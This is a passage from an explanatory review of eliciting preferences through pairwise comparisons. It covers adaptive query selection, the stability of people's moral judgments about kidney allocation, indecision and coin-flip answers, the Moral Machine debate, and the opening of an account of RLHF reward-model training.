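Some of the respondents whose weights changed began by weighing every feature and then simplified to one, as people may do to save effort. Others did the reverse, or switched to unrelated weights. An adaptive learner that doesn't account for the change keeps choosing queries to refine an outdated estimate of the respondent's weights, whereas random queries don't depend on that estimate. With five features and an early change, BALD overtook random queries within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a later change, it could remain level with random queries or behind them until the end. Milder changes,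 such as narrowing to the four most important features, did much less damage.

The next group of respondents used rules that the learner could not represent. Some followed if-then rules with thresholds. Others let one feature change the weight of another, or relied on features that the learner never saw. No choice of queries can fix this, because the learner can at best find the linear weights closest to the respondent's rule. The queries also become less useful, since a comparison that best separates two sets of linear weights may reveal nothing about a threshold. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that answers collected for one kind of model can be poorly suited to training another. A researcher who discovers afterwards that many respondents use thresholds may therefore be better off with answers to randomly chosen queries.

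The effect of noise depends on its source. In one version, respondents scored both patients correctly and then made an error in comparing them, so most of their errors were on close calls. BALD coped well even when such errors were frequent, and could overtake random queries within 20 comparisons, because a learner can avoid these errors by asking about patients with clearly different scores. In the other version, the respondent's weights varied slightly from one answer to the next. Choosing patients who differ more doesn't help here, because a change in a weight matters more when the patients differ more on that feature. Real people sometimes answer the same kidney query differently on different days, but we can't tell from a changed answer which kind of noise caused it.

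These results come from simulations that drew respondents' weights at random, so a respondent was as likely to penalise any given feature as to reward it. Real people have more in common. Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing adaptive queries with a fixed list of the questions that revealed most about earlier respondents, which would be a tougher baseline than random queries.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

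Several recent methods try to model people's errors instead of assuming they make none. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, start from evidence that people offered the same gambles again make the same choice only about 75–85% of the time. Their method estimates the typical size of a person's errors together with the utility function, so nobody has to guess the error size beforehand. They tested the method on a simulated decision maker.

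Other methods assume that some answers are more reliable than others. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or so different that they have little in common to compare, so its program looks for pairs that are moderately far apart. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns vibration settings for devices, instead asks users how confident they are and gives more weight to comparisons they were sure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for respondents who overlook some features, and chooses queries using an assumption about which ones they will notice. If that assumption is wrong, the method may infer that someone doesn't care about a feature they overlooked.

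Zilberstein and colleagues tested their heart transplant method in simulation and on people. With six objectives, random queries failed to reach the required precision within 250 answers, while most of the adaptive methods reached it within about 50. When answers were error-free, their method and one based on binary search needed about equally few queries, but when the researchers added errors to the answers, their method's final error was 30% lower.

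The 26 people who completed the real survey needed between 17 and 74 queries. Each then answered ten random queries as a check, and the learned weights matched 75.8% of these answers. The figure rises to 91.2% if answers that the learned scores contradict by 0.1 or less also count as matches. This suggests that most of the failures were close calls, which adaptive methods handle best. However, the study left out people who quit, on average after about eight queries, and they may have been the ones who found the trade-offs hardest. It also had no group whose weights were learned from random queries alone, so the evidence for a saving over random queries comes from the simulations.

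### When adaptive queries are worth the trouble

Adaptive queries help little when answers are easy to get or already informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested this in chatbot training, where a learner can choose which pairs of responses to have compared. Adaptive selection brought no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the pairs a modern language model generates are varied enough that the learner can get most of what it needs from a random sample. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other AI models as judges. An earlier paper, *ActiveDPO* (2025), likewise predicts that different selection methods will perform about equally well on very noisy data.

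Human judgments about who should get a kidney are hard to collect, so it is valuable to need fewer of them. Adaptive questions can reduce the number needed only if the learner's model of how the respondent decides is roughly right, the respondent's priorities stay fairly steady during the survey, and errors occur mainly on close calls. Having few features also helps because later answers can then correct a misleading start. If a designer knows that one of these conditions fails, they can often adapt the method, for instance by giving recent answers more weight or using a model with thresholds.

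Designers seldom know this in advance, but they can find out by mixing some random queries into the survey. If the learned weights predict answers to the adaptive queries well but answers to the random queries badly, the model probably doesn't fit. If they predict recent answers to random queries worse than early ones, the respondent's priorities may have changed. The answers to random queries also remain useful if the researchers later switch to another model. Adding ten random queries to a survey of 40 adaptive ones makes it only a quarter longer, and lets researchers check whether the other 40 answers can be trusted.

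## Do people give the same moral judgment twice?

Simulations of adaptive queries have to assume how often respondents change their answers. Researchers rarely have data on this, because most ask each respondent each question only once. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people would give a kidney to Patient A rather than Patient B. This could mean that 60% always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that everyone wavers and chooses A six times out of ten. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), which studies choices between gambles, distinguishes these two sources of variation. Asking once gives 60% in both cases. If the researchers asked again, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 52% would in the second (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

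People expect more consistency from moral judgments than from tastes. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and denies it the next should have a reason.

### Asking about the same patients again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which online respondents chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognise.

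The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but kept only those who answered at least 300 of the 600 queries, leaving 19 and 52. For each person and each repeated comparison, they calculated response stability, the share of presentations in which the person gave their more frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A in eight out of ten presentations has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 presentations by tossing a coin would average about 59%, since one side usually comes up more often by luck.

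Stability was about 99% on the easy comparisons and between 86% and 88% on Study Two's controversial ones. It was 90% on the only comparison in Study One that really divided people. The paper's abstract gives instability on controversial scenarios as 10–18%, but its results for the individual scenarios range from 10% to 14%. A person with 14% instability would give different answers about a quarter of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24). Five of the 52 respondents in Study Two never departed from their usual answers, while some split theirs evenly on a controversial comparison.

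Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study over five sessions, with many more people and eight features per patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison. These figures cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of the 1,410 who began, 1,227 passed every attention check and 132 completed all five sessions. The study understates instability if careless people were quicker to quit, and it may also do so if people quit because they found the choices agonising, since hard choices produce the most changes. But those who stayed may have grown bored and careless, which would raise the figures.

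People also change their answers to other kinds of moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should cause one death to save five people. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% switched sides on a seven-point scale, with an average of 14%. That average counts contradictions between two answers, so it corresponds to an instability of only about 8% as the kidney studies measure it.

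### Why hard choices are less stable

Respondents can apparently give stable answers when patients differ in many ways, as long as most of the differences favour the same patient. Among the comparisons that Keswani and colleagues repeated, answers were most stable on the two in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Answers were less stable when all eight features split four against four, and when only four features differed, two in each patient's favour. In Study Two of the earlier paper, one easy comparison and all three controversial ones involved five differences, but answers were more stable on the easy one, at 99%.

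The difficulty of a comparison may vary from person to person, so Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each respondent's answers to the non-repeated comparisons and used it to score the patients in the repeated ones. A comparison should be harder for a respondent when the two patients' scores are closer. Answers were indeed less stable in those cases. Part of this link may be an artefact, because erratic answers lead to small fitted weights, which make every comparison look close. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size to avoid this problem, and still found a correlation of 0.43 between the score gap and stability on controversial comparisons.

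A Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern even for someone whose priorities never change. If one patient scores 1.8 points higher than the other, the person has an 86% chance of choosing that patient, which gives an instability of 14%. Changed answers alone are therefore not evidence that a person's values have changed or that the model is wrong. But they make learning harder, because the close calls that reveal most about the exact balance between a person's priorities are also the ones the person is least likely to answer the same way twice. A learner that always asks about the pair with the closest scores, as version-space selection does, will collect many of these unstable answers.

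The pattern extends beyond moral questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where their original preference had been slight.

### Do the underlying priorities change?

Repeated questions show whether an answer changed. To find out whether the priorities behind it changed as well, Keswani and colleagues measured model stability. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the models' agreement, corrected for chance:

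(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Low model stability may only mean that 60 answers are too few to fit a model reliably. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tests this by replacing the respondents' answers with those of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule without error. Without correcting for chance, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, compared with 80–81% for models of a real person's sessions and 73–75% for models of different people. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers. The researchers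 take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but the gap alone doesn't establish that, because someone with fixed priorities who makes occasional random errors would also fall short of 88%.

Keswani and colleagues found that models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests some real drift in people's priorities, because with fixed priorities and a constant rate of error, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. The correlation was only −0.12, though, so time explains little of the variation in agreement.

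They also divided respondents at the median of each measure. The largest groups were the 153 people who were unstable on both measures and the 147 who were stable on both. A neural network with Bradley-Terry scoring, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group. Some of the unstable group's extra error is unavoidable, since no model can predict random departures from a person's usual answers. However, when the researchers trained the network on a single session, its errors for the unstable group generally increased the further ahead it predicted. Random errors would be as common early on as later, so this is further evidence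 of drift.

### Inattention, shortcuts, reflection or no settled view

How a system should treat a changed answer depends on what caused the change. If the cause is inattention, changed answers should be quick, and some should occur on easy questions. Study Two found the opposite. On one controversial comparison, respondents spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. A pop-up window asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of presentations. Inattention may still explain some people's changes, since respondents who were unstable on both of Keswani and colleagues' measures answered faster than those whose answers changed but whose fitted models did not. If a respondent is careless, a system should follow their usual answer and ignore the departures.

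Other respondents seem to have simplified their decision rule as they went along. In both groups with stable answers, the fitted models gave more weight to the most important feature in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that tired people may have stopped considering everything, in which case a system should follow their earlier answers. They also suggest that practice may have taught people what they cared about most, in which case the later answers are better. A long break could help distinguish these explanations, because neglected features should regain their weight if tiredness was the cause. Among those who completed all five sessions, people with stable answers tended to report more features as important than their fitted models used. This slightly favours the view that they were taking a shortcut, although people don't always know what influences their choices.

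A change that comes from reflection should last, and the person should be able to explain it. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their respondents back for a third session. Someone who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again, back to their original side. Only 16–19% of the changes came from people who reported changing their mind after thought or discussion. Reflection therefore explains few of the changes in this study, but nobody had asked the respondents to reflect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which thinking about reasons made people's choices more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. A system should follow the later answer when a person has reconsidered and stands by it, but designers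 will probably have to prompt people to think if they want such answers.

The remaining possibility is that a respondent has no settled view to report. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment that asked people some questions about gambles several times in a row and told them the questions would repeat. Even then, 71% gave different answers, almost always on questions where neither option was clearly better. Forgetting or a change of mood can hardly explain that. The paper also describes an experiment in which people could take €7.50 for themselves, have €5 each go to themselves and another person, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when the choice was between money and a mug for themselves. Some people may therefore prefer leaving a decision to chance over making it themselves when fairness is at stake.

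People without a settled view may also build one from whatever the question brings to mind. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies in which 719 participants judged two acts: killing one person directly to save many, and killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that judgments constructed this way still carry some information about what a person considers relevant, whereas an answer from someone with no opinion carries none.

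For such respondents, treating either answer as their preference would be arbitrary. A system could record that they have no clear preference and leave the case to a person or a lottery. It can't treat the patients as interchangeable because, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* notes, the patients themselves care about the outcome.

Showing people their conflicting answers and asking which, if either, they stand by could help separate all four explanations. Someone who was careless or took a shortcut would probably correct an answer, someone who had reflected would defend the later one, and someone with no settled view might endorse both or neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a similar test with gambles. Participants first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and many revised choices that broke those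 rules. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes. *On choice inconsistency* argues that an outside planner can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the mistake, and that the person may consider neither a mistake. That is a good reason to ask people, but they may choose one answer just to appear consistent.

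### Do errors cancel out across a population?

A designer who only wants the majority's view might reply that individual errors don't matter, because with enough respondents they cancel out. Sometimes this is nearly true. Suppose 70% of people favour Patient A when they consider the case carefully, and people on both sides depart from their considered answer 14% of the time. Patient A's share of the recorded choices is then

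0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 64%

A still wins, so the errors don't matter if the system needs only the winner. But they make a 70% majority look like 64%, however many people take part. A system that uses the size of a majority to decide how much a feature should count would give this feature too little weight.

If people on one side answer less consistently than people on the other, the recorded majority can flip. Suppose 55% of people favour A but answer B 20% of the time, while the 45% who favour B answer A only 5% of the time. A's recorded share is then 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46%, so B wins. Surveying more people would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

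Some evidence suggests that people who judge inconsistently also tend to hold different opinions from those who judge consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of requests. This does not prove that the removed ratings were mistaken. A rater who puts almost everything near 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link. But the result shows that how researchers treat inconsistent raters can change the outcome.

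Errors also don't cancel out when something shifts everyone's judgments in the same direction. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save more, and on average they found the sacrifice less acceptable in the second session. A survey of people seeing these dilemmas for the first time would give a different average from a survey of people seeing them for the second time, however many people took part.

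Averaging many answers from the same person can help where averaging across people doesn't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that most changes came from many people reversing one or two judgments each, and they suggest that whatever distorts single judgments largely averages out across several dilemmas. That favours methods that estimate a few weights from many answers, especially for a decision aid meant to reflect one doctor's views, since other people's answers can't replace that doctor's. Averaging doesn't correct for an influence that affects most of a person's answers, such as tiredness that makes them ignore the same feature for the rest of a session.

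## What do forced choices between two cases leave out?

A single forced choice between two kidney patients doesn't show whether the person found it easy or was torn and might answer differently if asked again. Forced choices also cover one case at a time, so they can leave out how a system treats everyone over many cases, which some people care about most. Flanigan and Si study both problems by modeling a person who has several priorities and can't always resolve conflicts between them.

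### One person with several priorities

The model starts from decision rules, which specify what a system will do in every case it might face. For example, if a runaway trolley must hit one of two groups, a rule determines which group to spare for every possible pair. A priority is one standard for judging these rules. Flanigan and Si's main example is a person with three priorities: save as many people as possible, save members of one's own family, and spread harm proportionately across protected groups. Each rule has a score on every priority, and each priority has a weight for its importance. The weights add up to 1.

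When this person answers a query about a single case, each priority may provide a reason for one option, the other, or neither. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are equivalent to their model when two conditions hold. First, every priority is separable, meaning the reasons it provides in one case don't depend on what the rule does in other cases. Second, the person can always reduce the reasons on both sides to a single difference in scores, so any hesitation is random noise. They then drop one condition at a time to see what goes wrong.

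### When the answer depends on other cases

Suppose two kidneys become available, and both times the choice is between a patient from group A and a patient from group B. The patient who is passed over stays on dialysis. A respondent wants this harm to fall equally on the two groups, and so gives one point to any rule that gives each group one kidney:

| First kidney | Second kidney | Score |
|---|---|---|
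| Group A | Group A | 0 |
| Group A | Group B | 1 |
| Group B | Group A | 1 |
| Group B | Group B | 0 |

Suppose a respondent believes that two kidneys should go to different groups, one to group A and one to group B. If asked only which group should get the first kidney, the respondent has no fixed answer, because it depends on which group gets the second. This is true even though the respondent knows exactly which allocation rules are acceptable.

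Flanigan and Si call a priority like this perfectly inseparable, because across all possible rules the reasons for the two answers are equally strong and cancel out. They prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal how much such a priority matters. If two people have the same priorities, except that one of them also has a perfectly inseparable one, they will answer every query the same way, apart from a possible difference in how noisy their answers are. The extra priority could have any weight from zero to just under 1, and nobody could tell from the answers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, and neither does knowing in advance that the person may have this priority.

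A learner can fit the answers perfectly and still choose nearly the worst rule. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, someone has to divide two equally useful goods between a relative and a stranger, and cares a lot about equal shares and a little about family. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving one good to each person scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the wish for equal shares cancels out of every answer, so the answers favour the relative both times. A standard learner concludes that only family matters and gives the relative both goods, which scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The worst rule, which gives the stranger both, scores 0.

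Few real priorities will balance so exactly. When they don't, the answers contain some evidence of the priority, but a standard learner can still learn the wrong rule from them. Suppose the respondent wants 60% of kidneys to go to group A, and penalises a rule by the squared distance from the target shares. The penalty is 0.02 if each group gets one kidney, 0.32 if group A gets both and 0.72 if group B gets both. Choosing group A for the first kidney lowers the penalty by 0.70 if the second goes to group B, and raises it by 0.30 if the second goes to group A. On average, choosing group A lowers the penalty by 0.20, and the same is true for the second kidney. The respondent therefore leans towards group A both times, and the learner gives both kidneys to group A, although one kidney each would have been much closer to the target.

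These results assume that respondents give equal weight to every way the other cases might turn out. Real respondents may have a particular history in mind. Someone who believes that group B has usually lost out may favour its patients for that reason, and a learner could wrongly infer a preference that should continue after the imbalance has gone. Designers could reduce this problem by including the history in the query, such as how many of the last 100 kidneys went to each group. The proof covers only queries that omit this information.

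### The dispute over the Moral Machine

Equal treatment is another priority that concerns the whole rule. It requires a system to decide a case the same way if only a protected characteristic, such as a patient's race, changes. Respondents can't express this priority in a forced choice between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, because they have to pick one.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that forced choices distorted the results of the Moral Machine. Visitors' choices suggested that people wanted self-driving cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray attribute this apparent preference for inequality to the format of the questions. Paulo and Bigman point out that many people prefer to treat the two sides "equally" when given that as a third option.

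In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's researchers argued that "equality" is loaded language (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They noted that when Bigman and Gray used a less positive framing in their second study, the share of "equality" answers was 16 to 27 percentage points lower for half of the questions. Paulo and Bigman accept that the third option is an improvement, but argue that "equal" treatment can mean different things to different people. One respondent might want the car to choose at random, while another wants it to ignore gender and decide on other grounds. Forced choices almost certainly overstated how much people want gender or wealth to count, but the size of the error depends on how researchers word the alternative.

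### Conflict and indifference

The second problem arises even when every priority is separable. Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each option separately. For every priority that favours the first option, they multiply its weight by how strongly it favours that option, and the sum is s⁺. The corresponding sum for the second option is s⁻. They then calculate two quantities:

- Total evidence: r = s⁺ + s⁻
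- Decisiveness: k = s⁺ − s⁻

Suppose a respondent weights dependents and waiting time at 0.5 each, and both features range from 0 to 1. In one query, Patient A leads by 0.9 on dependents and Patient B leads by 0.8 on waiting time, so s⁺ is 0.45 and s⁻ is 0.40. In another, A leads by 0.12 on dependents and B leads by 0.02 on waiting time.

| Query | s⁺ | s⁻ | Total evidence r | Decisiveness k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
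| Large differences | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Small differences | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A Bradley-Terry learner uses only k, so it treats the two queries alike. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts a 62% chance of choosing A in each.

Flanigan and Si use r to tell the two queries apart. A person is indifferent when r is below a threshold. When r is above it, the person is in conflict if the size of k, ignoring its sign, is less than a certain fraction of r. Suppose the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25. In the first query, k falls short of the 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21 needed for a clear choice, so the respondent is in conflict. In the second, r is only 0.07, so the respondent is indifferent. An indifferent person loses little whichever patient the system picks, but a person in conflict sees a serious loss either way.

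### How often would people rather not choose?

Signs of indecision are common when people explain their choices aloud. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews about kidney patients, looking for hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, discomfort, and statements that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight interviews the signs appeared in two or more of the three comparisons. One participant, choosing between 10 more years for a patient with a dependent and 20 more years for a patient without one, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count probably overstates how often people are torn, because phrases such as "I guess" are common in ordinary speech and the interviewers had deliberately included difficult comparisons.

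In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when respondents can decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of online workers. The 60 workers in the first group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the second could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

If people choose the coin only when they see no difference between the patients, they should pick at random when they have to choose. Comparing the two groups tests this. In the group that could choose the coin, the more popular patient in each pair received an average of 77% of the votes when each coin flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% when coin flips were left out. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about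 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Most of these respondents therefore seem to have leaned toward one patient but not wanted to act on that leaning.

Both differences were statistically significant, although the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the certainty. The effect was large on some pairs. In one, 54 of 60 people chose the same patient when they had to choose, but only 22 of 62 did when the coin was available, and 35 chose the coin. Forced choice changed how strong people's preferences appeared, but the more popular patient was the same in both groups on all 15 pairs.

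The strength of a preference matters when a learner turns answers into weights. McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Respondents who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A learner trained only on the forced answers will give one weekly drink a large weight because nearly everyone chose the same way. The patient who drinks slightly more may then be denied a kidney for a reason that most respondents considered too weak to decide the matter.

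### Why people choose the coin

McElfresh and colleagues also tried to work out why people were indecisive. They asked 132 new respondents to judge 40 random pairs each, again with the coin as an option. Twenty-six never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of the answers and tested them on the rest. Five of the models represented different reasons for choosing the coin:

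| The respondent flips a coin when | Best model for |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 people |
| Both patients score highly | 22 people |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 people |
| Both patients score poorly | 8 people |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 people |

A neural network was best for 30 of the remaining 36 people, but it doesn't explain their indecision. The usual assumption, in the first row, was the best explanation for only about a quarter of the respondents. Twenty training answers per person are too few to be confident about any individual, and the models often predicted almost equally well. Still, the best explanation varied enough between people that it is unsafe to assume every coin flip means the respondent considers the two cases equal.

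The zero in the last row does not rule out conflict as an explanation, because that model is an extreme version of it, in which people reach a decision only if one patient is better in every respect. Flanigan and Si describe their own idea of conflict as a mixture of the first two rows, in which both patients have strong claims and the claims are nearly balanced.

People may also choose a coin flip because they think a lottery is fair, or because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. The option's wording affects which of these reasons it captures. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models a third answer to similar questions, worded as "Flip a coin" in one experiment and with phrases such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. Someone could agree that both patients deserve the kidney and still want a doctor to decide.

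### What forced answers do to the learned weights

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure the damage when people resolve their indecision in ways the learner doesn't expect. They simulated 40 respondents with random weights on five features and set both thresholds at 0.25. When a respondent had a clear preference, they answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. When they were conflicted or indifferent, they answered by one of three other methods. The learner chose its queries adaptively and assumed that every answer followed Bradley-Terry. It then used the learned weights to pick one of five candidates in new cases.

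| How respondents settle indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours either side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the shortfall from the best available choices, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. By this measure, forcing an answer does little harm. Random answers add noise but don't push the weights in any particular direction, and people who follow their top priority exaggerate something they do care about. Choosing the candidate most like oneself is worse because it adds a bias unrelated to the person's priorities.

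The weights themselves were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. This matters if someone reads the weights as a statement of what the respondent values. The last column shows the loss in the worst case that the researchers' program could construct. That case may never occur, but a system that makes decisions about people for years will handle some unusual cases, and a low average loss does not protect the patients in them.

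These simulated respondents always acted on their true weights when they weren't indecisive. Real respondents also make mistakes and use shortcuts, so the figures isolate the effect of indecision and don't predict a survey's total error.

### Can "cannot decide" save questions?

An indecisive answer can be more informative than a choice. Take again the respondent for whom one dependent is worth somewhere between 0 and 10 years of waiting. Suppose we know that this person can't decide whenever the two sides are within a year of balancing, and we ask them to weigh one dependent against five extra years. A forced choice would narrow the range to five years, while "cannot decide" would narrow it to two, between four and six.

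Flanigan and Si compared learners that used reports of indecision with a learner that received only forced answers. To favor forced choice, they had the forced respondents follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even when indecisive. They measured the total error in the weights, which can't exceed 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used reports of indecision brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 queries, while the learner with forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100.

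A learner that estimated the thresholds along the way did almost as well as one that knew them in advance. The gain disappeared when both thresholds were very high, since nearly every answer was then indecisive. Forced choice did better in that setting, but only because the simulated respondents could still make informative choices when they were extremely indecisive, which real people may be unable to do.

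The simulations favour the new buttons in several ways. The simulated respondents reported indifference exactly when total evidence fell below the threshold, so each report gave the learner reliable information about the weights. Real people's thresholds will vary slightly from question to question. Flanigan and Si also acknowledge that people may overuse the option to avoid effort, and that the savings could be smaller when a survey asks random questions. The result is good evidence that indecision can contain useful information, but a fourfold saving is too much to expect from a real survey.

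Letting people report indecision can make the learner less accurate if it discards those reports. In the same simulation, a learner that discarded every indecisive answer had an error of 0.34 after 100 queries, about twice that of the learner with forced answers. The discarded answers aren't a random sample, so the remaining ones are biased. A similar problem affects Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties there are most common between closely matched chatbots, and that discarding them makes some small differences look larger than they do when ties are counted.

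### Which remedy is worth its cost?

There are good reasons to force a choice. Only one patient can receive a kidney, so a system that never makes hard choices leaves them to somebody else. Forced answers show which way people lean when they have to decide, and in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment these leanings were far from random. The simulations also suggest that forcing an answer does little harm on average, so it may be good enough if a designer needs only the majority's choice in typical cases. It also stops respondents from skipping the difficult questions, which are often the ones the designer most needs answered.

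Even when the system has to choose, a survey can let respondents report that they are torn. The designer can then decide separately what the system should do in those cases, such as hold a lottery, ask a doctor or follow the respondent's slight leaning. A forced choice settles that question by default, because it records a slight leaning as a firm preference.

A single "cannot decide" button therefore seems worthwhile when designers want to interpret the weights or identify hard cases, provided that the learner uses the answers. Its main weakness is that respondents may press it to save effort, which designers can check for using response times. In the repeated kidney surveys, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so quick presses on easy questions would suggest laziness more than conflict. Designers could also limit overuse by keeping the forced choice and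 then asking how difficult it was. Respondents can't skip the question, and the learner gets both their leaning and an indication of how much to trust it.

Separate buttons for conflict and indifference made almost no difference to learning speed in Flanigan and Si's simulations. The distinction is more useful once the system is running. When people are indifferent, a designer can decide on other grounds, such as cost or the preferences of people who do care. When they are in conflict, the case may need human judgment. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses "incomparable" answers as the main sign that a person has several conflicting objectives. It distinguishes them from abstention, which in machine learning means declining to answer because of uncertainty. Respondents may struggle to make such distinctions on every question, so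 it might be better to ask why only after they say they can't decide.

Adding more answer buttons doesn't let people express priorities about the rule as a whole. Someone who wants harm to fall equally on two groups may press "cannot decide" when asked about one kidney, but the answer won't show why. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly how the system should and shouldn't behave, turning each priority into a formula, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this with people, and a formula could misstate what someone meant. "Save as many people as possible" could mean saving the larger group in as many cases as possible, or rejecting any rule that fails to save the larger group even once.

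A respondent who is asked for priorities may say that equal shares matter, but the learner still doesn't know how much. Flanigan and Si's proof still applies to that weight, so if the priority is perfectly inseparable, comparisons of single cases can't show whether it counts for 5% or 95%. To find out, the learner has to ask about whole patterns of decisions, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants. For example, it might ask how many additional deaths the respondent would accept in return for a more equal distribution of kidneys. That question is much harder to answer than a choice between two patients, and many people may be just as torn about it.

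## What do comparisons of chatbot answers reveal about values?

When respondents compare chatbot answers, the learner takes the whole text of each answer as input, so respondents can reward any quality of an answer, including those no researcher thought of. Designers don't have to list the features that count, as they must in a survey about kidney patients. But two answers usually differ in dozens of ways at once, and a respondent's choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

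### How RLHF uses comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

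The rankings train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer and produces a number r. For each comparison, the training procedure calculates a loss:

−log s(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

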